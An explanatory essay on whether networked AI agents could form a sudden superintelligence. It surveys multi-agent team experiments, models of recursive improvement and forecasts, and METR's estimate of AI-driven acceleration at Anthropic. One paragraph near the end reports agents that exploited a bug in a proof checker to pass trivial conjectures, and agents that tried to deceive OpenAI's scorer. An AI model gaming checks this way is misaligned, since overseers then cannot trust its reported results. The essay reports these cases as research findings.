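| Tasks | Single agent | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
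|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
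| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied by task. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can follow regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator can then combine their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to build, although only the builder was needed, and the agents used up their budget talking to each other.

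Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough. The office tasks are an exception, and the formula behind the threshold explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores. The general pattern is still plausible, because a team has little to add when one agent can already do the job. So as models improve, they will no longer need teams for many of today's tasks, but people will give them harder ones where teams may still help.

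In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also reports that errors multiplied 17.2-fold among independent agents but 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. Those larger figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often the teams failed. An orchestrator that checks the work probably helps, but by much less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

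The models in the experiment are also much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, and results from a team of four are weak evidence of how a network of thousands would perform.

### Larger teams on harder tasks

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents. They used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on twelve tasks that included writing fast code for graphics chips, designing a structure and attacking a web browser. Each agent had 12 hours and could check its progress with an automatic scorer. The researchers compared 100 agents working alone, in ten separate teams of ten, and in one team of 100. In every case, only the best result counted.

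The ten small teams beat the lone agents on ten of the twelve tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The largest gain came from rewriting the proof of a theorem so that a computer could check it, a task on which the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. The researchers tried the big team on only four tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all of them, by 8% to 30%. The big team did worse with 100 agents than with 64, and on two tasks it did worse than the best lone agent.

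A short calculation helps to explain the result. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much they vary), the best of N independent attempts is on average

μ + σ·a(N),

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying items in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula therefore gives about 82 points for the best of 100 lone agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. Lone agents get more attempts, but teams start from a much higher average. One big team has only a single attempt, so it gains nothing from luck and has to rely entirely on its average.

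On eight of the twelve tasks, ten agents that talked also did better than the best of ten that didn't, so the improvement did not come only from extra attempts. Team members could read and write on a shared forum and had no assigned roles. They soon began to mark their reports with words like "WIN" and "FAIL", and they built on each other's successes. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads good ideas efficiently, but Wang and colleagues think it also makes a large team settle on one approach too early.

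Adding a manager made the teams worse on all three tasks for which the researchers report a comparison. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for unmanaged teams. Workers in the managed teams could not communicate with each other and had to wait for instructions, so this is evidence against managing teams this way, not against orchestrators in general. In Kim and colleagues' study, the agents doing financial analysis performed best with an orchestrator.

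At equal cost, teams of the small model also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, on four of eight tasks. This supports the economic side of the patchwork argument, since a business could sometimes replace an expensive agent with a group of cheap ones. But every task had an automatic scorer, and without one somebody would have to work out which team had done best. The evidence about large teams is thin, because the researchers ran each large size only one to five times. The forum's index also showed the largest teams only the newest and unread posts, which may have held them back.

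Another possibility is that agents need to learn how to work together. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to act as an organisation, with a "CEO" agent that could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents were copies of one model and received the same reward for the group's result. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as an organisation. It did better as an organisation on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 percentage points on average, though not in coding. Two models without this training did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16.

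During training, the agents also developed a hierarchy that nobody had specified. The share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11% in software projects, and peer review became more common.

However, extra computing power explains most of the improvement. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as the whole organisation, it closed about four fifths of the gap. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

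Cost also limits team size. In app-building tests, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, making each agent more expensive to run. Token use measures efficiency, not the quality of the apps, so a customer with enough money might still prefer a larger team.

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to settle a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a flow obeying these equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort cost millions of dollars and used an unreleased model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

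OpenAI describes several groups of agents whose members could exchange messages with each other. The company's researchers planned the search. They chose the question and gave the groups different versions of it, so that some tried to prove the conjecture and others to disprove it. The result shows how much a large organised group can achieve in one field. Measuring how much the messages contributed would require running 10,000 copies of the same model without them. The stronger model may have mattered more than either the messages or the number of agents.

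### Groups without assigned roles

A network that forms by itself has nobody to divide up the work, so its agents would have to find different roles on their own. Riedl studied this with a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to each other, do not know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 50 and everyone says 10, the total is too high. If everyone then says 2, it is too low. The group can swing back and forth for a long time unless some agents hold steady while others adjust.

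Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a personality and a life story. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The life stories gave agents consistent differences in behavior, and the extra instruction helped these differences serve the common goal. But the three conditions had similar success rates. The combination of a shared aim and complementary roles did predict success, though neither was enough alone.

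In preliminary tests with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The game is deliberately awkward for groups, since a single agent could find the number by repeatedly halving the range. The study therefore examines how agents coordinate and does not show whether a group can outperform one agent.

At the other extreme, *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 174,458 active accounts on Moltbook, the social network for agents. It found that 93.5% of posts received no reply. A few very active accounts dominated the discussions that did occur, and the other participants rarely interacted with each other. On a scale where 1 means that all members of a group are equally well connected, Moltbook scored 0.41, while face-to-face conversations at a scientific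 conference scored 0.69.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections limits agent societies more than the ability of their members does. They tested this with 1,040 simulations in which 100 simple programs could adopt a new convention. In some simulations, the programs met in groups of three and adopted the convention if most of their companions had. The convention then died out when it started with 5% support, but spread to about 97% of the programs when it started with 15%.

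This shows that a society can change suddenly once it passes a threshold, but it is less clear that group discussion is what agent societies lack. When the same programs met only in pairs, a convention that 5% of them supported at first spread to about 91%. Pairs did better than groups from a small start, which fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion.

They also ran discussions among agents based on 22 language models and found the same pattern of connections whichever model they used. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers decided who would talk to whom. But the choice of model clearly affected the agents' behaviour too, since almost every agent adopted the convention under some models and hardly any did under others.

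Tests for coordinated activity flagged 66% of the Moltbook accounts as possible puppets, and we can't tell from a single website whether its design or its agents caused the lack of discussion. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that spreading a convention is different from solving a problem. The study is good evidence that putting a very large number of agents in one place does not automatically produce cooperation, but it doesn't show that a better-designed network would fail.

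### The argument from human history

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown socially, so the usual picture of one machine improving itself until it surpasses everyone is almost certainly wrong. Primates that lived in larger groups developed greater intelligence. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate work that none of them understood as a whole. For example, a Sumerian scribe could record grain deliveries without knowing how the economy worked.

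On this view, AI continues the sequence. Language models learn from the written record of human society, and Evans and colleagues expect the next advance to come from billions of people working with a still larger number of agents. They cite their own research, which found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate a debate between several points of view as they work through a problem. The debates appeared when developers rewarded the models for correct answers, not for debating, and encouraging more debate improved the answers.

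The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, that groups can also be collectively stupid. Science employs more and more people but produces less per unit of effort, which suggests that collective intelligence does not keep growing with size. Perhaps human collective intelligence brought us this far, but its benefits and drawbacks now roughly cancel out. In that case, agents that learned from us might stall at the same point. Holme doesn't claim to know that this is so, and recommends finding out before going further. The post also advises against arguing from analogies with human society, since future agents may resemble us less and less.

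Holme is right about the analogy, because people in a company have lived different lives and know different things, which is much less true of copies of one model. The historical advances also took centuries or longer, so they offer little support for a sudden change by 2029. The research on internal debate is more direct evidence that argument improves reasoning, but if one model can hold the debate by itself, it may not need other agents.

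Holme's comparison with science has a similar weakness. Discoveries may be getting harder because researchers have already made the easy ones, not because large groups think badly. The results of experiments with agents are more mixed than either side's argument suggests, since small teams often help and larger ones sometimes undo the benefit. Evans and colleagues would probably take this as a reason to design better institutions for agents, their main recommendation, but a carefully designed institution is very different from a superintelligence that nobody planned.

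### Gains that pay for a larger group

Even a modest benefit from teamwork could matter if it grew over time. Genewein and colleagues describe a "cooperative" form of recursive improvement, in which a group improves through how it is organised, without its members having to invent better models.

1. Agents divide the work, and each concentrates on what it does best.
2. The group then needs less computing power or money to produce the same results.
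3. It spends the savings on more agents.
4. A larger group has room for specialists that would not have been worth running before, and these produce further savings.

Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with every physics book available. He had the time because other people farmed. This differs from simply adding agents because the group produces the resources for its own growth and can repeat the process.

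Suppose a group of 100 agents finds a division of labour that cuts its costs by 10%. It can then run 111 agents for the same money. If it found another 10% saving every round, it would have about 287 agents after ten rounds. If each saving were half as large as the one before, it would level off at about 123. The outcome depends on whether later specialists save as much as the first ones did, which nobody has measured for AI agents. Adding agents also doesn't always help. In testing, the team of 100 did worse than the team of 64.

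There is also little sign that the process has started, because current groups of agents still gain mostly from working in parallel. That makes a group faster, but it doesn't free up resources as a real division of labour does, since ten agents that finish in a tenth of the time cost at least as much as one. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether this will change. It might if businesses find it profitable to train many narrow models, but general models could also become so cheap and capable that narrow ones aren't worth training.

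### Planned teams and groups that form by themselves

The evidence supports a real but limited advantage for teams that people organise on purpose. A small team with shared notes can do better than the same number of separate agents when the work can be divided and a program can score the results. No experiment so far shows a team of mediocre agents becoming superhuman across many fields. The proof about fluid flow concerned a single problem and came from a group whose members were already among the most capable in existence.

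This does not rule out a superintelligent group. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to believe that millions or billions of human-level agents, each much faster than a person, would not amount to a superintelligence. That seems right, at least for work that agents can do in parallel and without waiting for physical experiments. Speed and numbers can help a group outperform large organisations even if teamwork adds nothing else. However, the argument starts from agents that are each as capable as a person in nearly every field. The experiments give much less reason to think that connecting less capable agents could make up for what each one lacks.

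The case is weaker still for groups that form by themselves. Wang and colleagues' unmanaged teams are the most encouraging example, because the agents developed their own habits and did better without a manager. But somebody had put them together, given them the same task and provided a scorer so they could tell when they were improving. Agents that meet on the open internet have different owners and tasks, and usually no common measure of success. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that prices could provide one in a market for agents' services, but no experiment has yet tested whether such a market can solve problems across many fields that its best member cannot.

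## What could make the change sudden

Large companies and markets took decades or centuries to develop, so anyone who expects a networked superintelligence to form within months has to explain why it would form so much faster. The main possible explanations are a threshold in how well agents are connected, a better orchestrator, rapid adoption, and recursive improvement. Recursive improvement has the most evidence, but it also depends least on a network.

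### Three meanings of "sudden"

The change could be a real jump in ability. For example, a group of agents that cannot design a working engine in March might be able to by June.

A gradual rise can also seem sudden to people who notice it late. A company might automate its research over two years and tell nobody, or a patchwork AGI might form without anyone recognising it. Late discovery is dangerous because it leaves little time to respond. Better monitoring would help people notice a gradual rise earlier, but it would not slow one that is actually sudden.

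The way people score ability can produce a jump too. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such jobs. At 90% it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The agent's accuracy on each step improves smoothly, but the share of jobs it finishes jumps. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparent leaps in AI models' abilities may be artefacts of this kind of scoring.

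*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) gives other examples. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If an agent stops making mistakes on some kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, although its reliability has only reached 100%.

A jump in the score from 12% to 82% can still matter in practice, because a customer who needs all 20 steps gets nothing from an agent that fails at the nineteenth. Researchers can check whether the agent's ability at each step also jumped by scoring the steps separately as well as the whole job.

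### A threshold in connectivity

Networks can change abruptly as they gain links. Suppose every pair of agents in a large network is equally likely to be linked. While the average number of links per agent is below one, the agents form only small, separate clusters. Once the average passes one, a giant cluster appears that contains a substantial share of all the agents. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi described this effect in 1960.

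To find the size of the giant cluster, let S be the share of the n agents that belong to it, so that it has Sn members.

1. Each agent has c links on average, so the chance of a link between any two agents is about c/n.
2. An agent is outside the giant cluster only if it has no link to any of the Sn members. The chance of this is (1 − c/n)^(Sn), which is very close to exp(−cS) when n is large. (Here exp is the exponential function.)
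3. The share of agents outside the cluster is also 1 − S. Therefore

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. When S is small, the right-hand side is slightly less than cS, so a second solution can exist only if c is greater than 1. That solution is about 0.18 when c is 1.1, 0.58 when c is 1.5, and 0.94 when c is 3. In a network of a million agents, raising the average from 0.9 to 1.1 links per agent takes the total from 450,000 links to 550,000. The largest cluster then grows from at most a few thousand agents to about 176,000.

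This jump is real, but it only changes which agents can reach each other. The equation leaves out what the agents send, whether anyone reads it and whether it is true. The telephone network connects billions of people without being intelligent. The threshold is also very low. Agents with web access can already reach one another, so if connection were enough to produce superintelligence, it should already exist. About 1.6 million agents had registered on Moltbook by early 2026, but hardly any of their posts received a reply.

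Thresholds can also affect what a group does. Lu and colleagues tested groups of three in which some programs supported a new convention from the start. When that share was 10%, almost none of the programs adopted the convention in some runs and about 96% did in others, with no run ending between 30% and 70%. A useful habit, such as checking other agents' work, might spread through a network in the same way, but the network would still need agents that can do the work.

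### A better orchestrator

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly if an existing network got a smarter orchestrator. The agents and tools would already be there, and the new software would be better at matching them to tasks. Suppose a job has 20 parts, and the old orchestrator finds a capable agent for each part 90% of the time. It completes only 12% of jobs, because all 20 matches have to be right. A new orchestrator that is right 99% of the time completes 82%. Thousands of businesses could install it within a week.

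How much a better orchestrator could improve a network depends on what was limiting the network. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes that research output depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that divides, coordinates and combines their work. This technology includes software for running teams of agents. If a network has far more agents than it can coordinate, a better orchestrator helps at once, but the improvement ends when coordination is no longer the scarcer of the two. Trammell thinks that replacing human researchers with AI could bring one large jump in coordination, because new agents can share their records and start with the same knowledge, without years of training.

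A better orchestrator is the most plausible way for a network to improve abruptly without its individual agents improving. However, it can only make better use of abilities the agents already have, and nobody has measured how much of today's agents' ability is unused. The improvement would still count as unplanned if the company released the orchestrator only to reduce its customers' bills.

### Fast adoption

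A network might also grow powerful quickly if businesses joined it quickly. Tomašev and colleagues argue that its density depends on how easily businesses can replace human work with agents. The network will stay sparse if replacing that work stays expensive, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, there could be "hyper-adoption", in which the agent economy becomes complex faster than people can build safeguards for it.

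Earlier technologies spread more slowly. Many factories that adopted electricity in the late nineteenth century replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old layout. The biggest gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around separate motors for each machine. Economists call this pattern the "productivity J-curve". Measured productivity falls at first, because firms spend time and money reorganising, and later rises above its starting point. Information technology showed a similar pattern. An insurance company that adopts agents may have to tidy its records, retrain its staff and decide who pays for mistakes before it benefits.

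Agents could spread faster than electric motors because they are software and can do some of the reorganising themselves. They are also becoming cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in three years and $250,000 in six. But cheap agents may still be hard to connect. A lower price alone won't persuade a hospital to open its patient records to an outside agent.

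Fast adoption could therefore enlarge a useful network within months, but it explains less about how the network became useful. It could more easily cause people to notice the change late, because the usual statistics may show little benefit from what firms are building while they are still reorganising.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Recursive improvement can produce a real jump without any threshold. Let A be the ability of AI systems compared with today, so that A starts at 1. A simple model of the feedback is

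dA/dt = kA^(1+e).

The left-hand side is the speed of improvement, k sets the initial pace, and e measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. (Here e is an adjustable number, not the constant 2.718.) If e is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If e is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. If e is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite on a definite date.

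Suppose that k is 1 per year and e is 0.5.

1. The equation is then dA/dt = A^1.5, or A^(−1.5) dA = dt.
2. Adding up both sides from the start, when t = 0 and A = 1, gives 2 − 2/√A = t.
3. Solving for A gives A = 1/(1 − t/2)².

Ability is 4 times its starting level after one year, 16 times after 18 months and 100 times after less than 22 months. It becomes infinite after two years, when exponential growth with the same k would have multiplied it by only 7.4. In general, ability becomes infinite after 1/(ke) years, so with e = 0.1 it would take ten years. Even if researchers knew that e was positive, a small error in its value could move the date from before 2029 to well after it.

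Real ability will not become infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Ord argues that the equation leaves out the "generation time", the time AI takes to go around the feedback loop once. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computing speed doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

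But suppose that each doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because developers have to train a new model each time. Speed then reaches 16 times its original level after three years and nine months, and multiplies by 16 every year after that. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero, as truly vertical growth would require. But a takeoff could still be sudden, since a 16-fold increase in speed in a year could be fast enough.

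### When research outruns its own difficulty

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and several co-authors have studied when such acceleration would happen. Better AI provides more research labour, but discoveries become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Davidson, use λ for how strongly progress responds to extra labour and β for how quickly discoveries get harder. Once AI does all the research, the e in the growth equation equals λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, which researchers usually write as

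r = λ/β > 1.

Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when research effort doubles once. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging over these areas, they take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so e is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today about 17 months after AI starts doing all the research. Reaching this pace by the end of 2029 would therefore require full automation by about July 2028.

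These estimates are very uncertain: the 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas economists usually assume it doubles progress at most, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. Chan and colleagues also warn that the data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, which may make software research look more productive than it was.

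*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to the wider economy. In the extended model, growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of research. One runs between fields of research, as when better software helps chip designers. The other is economic, because higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years, which counted from now would be by the end of 2032.

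Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of 50% that software feedback could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for feedback through chip technology and 80% for feedback through chip production. Chip production is the most likely of the three to sustain acceleration, but it is also the slowest because chip factories take years to build.

### Why one company may be enough

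None of these models of sudden change depends on an open network. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. A company could use each improved model to develop the next almost immediately, without finding customers or trusting strangers' agents, and much of this could happen before outsiders knew.

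Agents that meet on the internet can share notes and write tools for each other, but they usually can't retrain the models they run on. Ord expects an agent to run out of improvements quickly if it redesigns only the software around its model. Agents on the open internet might contribute mainly by earning money that pays for research, but somebody would still have to use that money to build chips and power stations.

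### What could slow the feedback

Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles to superintelligence and say the size of each is an open question. One is the computing power needed to test new ideas. If these tests must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. The counterargument is that researchers can often predict large-scale results from small experiments, and AI may improve these predictions. Chan and colleagues say that settling this will require more data, much of which only AI companies have.

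Energy and money could also run short. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective computing power 4.5-fold a year, so a shortage would slow progress without stopping it. They think continued growth until the end of the decade is credible because huge data centres are now being built.

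Some work takes time however many researchers there are. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because engineers have to test one improvement before they can build on it. For AI, the longest step is training, which can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving a model they have already trained or by making training more efficient, but there is no direct evidence of how much time this can save.

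The delays are longer outside computing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A superintelligence has to outperform large organisations in nearly every field, so an explosion in software could produce superhuman programmers well before a superintelligence.

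Discoveries also get harder. Improving computer chips at the historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could start running 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks. Trammell's analysis weakens this reply, because more researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them. If coordination improves as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as predicted. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or progress may settle at a higher but steady rate. Hardly anyone has studied which of these outcomes is more likely.

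Finally, a developer needs to know whether a new system is better than the old one. Existing tests quickly become too easy, and nobody knows how to build a practical test of general superhuman ability. Systems can also cheat on tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 simulation by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a mock conference tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace its conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread. Some other agents reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott. AI could help write tests and catch cheating. Developers could also judge systems by their scientific discoveries, but these come too rarely to guide rapid improvement. The problem remains unsolved in late 2026, and agents tried to deceive OpenAI's scorer in July, which suggests that it is serious.

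AI systems that learn from human concepts may be unable to form truly new ones, just as a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably not have arrived at general relativity. If this kept individual systems near human level, networks would become more important, because very large groups of these systems might still become superintelligent through speed and numbers.

### Thorstad's objection

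In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that predictions of explosive growth rest on assumptions their defenders have not adequately supported. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a short version on an online forum, explains his objection to Bostrom's model, in which the speed of improvement is the effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving the system further. Suppose AI provides all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I, and difficulty falls as 1/I. The speed is then proportional to I², which is the growth equation with e = 1. If difficulty stayed constant, growth would be only exponential, and if difficulty rose in proportion to I, growth would be linear. Thorstad thinks difficulty has been rising, because fifty years of enormous improvements in hardware have brought much smaller improvements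 in intelligence.

The estimates of r are the best reply to Thorstad's objection, since they measure the returns to software research directly. Ord's chess example also weakens the hardware argument, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. But the choice of scale is a problem for both sides, and the estimates do not exclude an r below 1. Thorstad's objection is therefore weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2024, though nobody has fully answered it. A takeoff could also be sudden without lasting explosive growth, if progress accelerated just long enough to reach superintelligence and then slowed down.

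### AI as a normal technology

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to the internet. As Genewein and colleagues describe this view, AI would change societies slowly enough for them to adapt without great disruption. The slow spread of electricity supports this view.

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be an exception. The work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies understand their own work better than anyone else's. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is very fast adoption, though by a company that builds the technology. Chan and colleagues also accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up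 technological progress as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

As a result, the normal-technology view looks weaker inside AI companies than in the rest of the economy. This counts against a sudden networked superintelligence in particular, because an open network has to grow in the wider economy, where thousands of businesses must connect their agents and trust them with important work. The fastest feedback is in AI companies, which do not need such a network.

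## What forecasters expect of the next few years, and how they reach their numbers

In November 2026 several forecasters concluded that AI could take over AI research as early as 2027. Their main evidence was a report that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did until late 2025. Others who read the same report expect slower progress, and new data from OpenAI and Google partly support their view.

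### Which event a forecast is about

Two forecasts that name the same year may be about different events. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly says a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

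An AI could count as a superhuman AI researcher if it invented better training methods than any person, even if it wrote bad contracts. A top-expert-dominating AI would have to write excellent contracts too, and a superintelligence would have to outperform whole organisations, not just the best individuals. These milestones might follow one another quickly, since automated researchers could help build more general systems, but someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 need not expect superintelligence by 2029.

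The meaning of "AGI" varies even more. One forecast that readers debated on Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The forecast covers only what AI could do, and much of the debate was about how many years employers would take to hand over those jobs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence that changed most minds is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic provided test scores for its internal models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers, surveys, counts of code, and records of its spending on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information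 it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the rest of the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

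The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at less well-specified work, such as deciding which program a company should write.

The result also depends on models that the public has not seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise steady progress. That view is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

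METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped to start it, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR did not think these could explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Most of this comes from AI assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

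METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not very confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted parts include much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings relied on that material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

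Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up as well. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

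METR's independence has limits too. It takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics worry about its reliance on Anthropic's cooperation. During the project, Anthropic offered one of the authors a job. The author declined, and METR has since tightened its rules for such cases. METR's arrangement with Anthropic gave outsiders far more information than they would otherwise have had, but nobody outside the two organisations can check the most important part of the argument.

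METR says its estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if further automation speeds up the work. It may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, its progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. But if a typical competitor had been gaining 13 points a year all along, Anthropic would now be only about 1.5 times as fast as that competitor.

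### Why a doubling would be a large effect

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better software. Computing power for training has kept growing at about its old pace, so software has to supply all the extra progress. If each had supplied half of the old progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software had supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.
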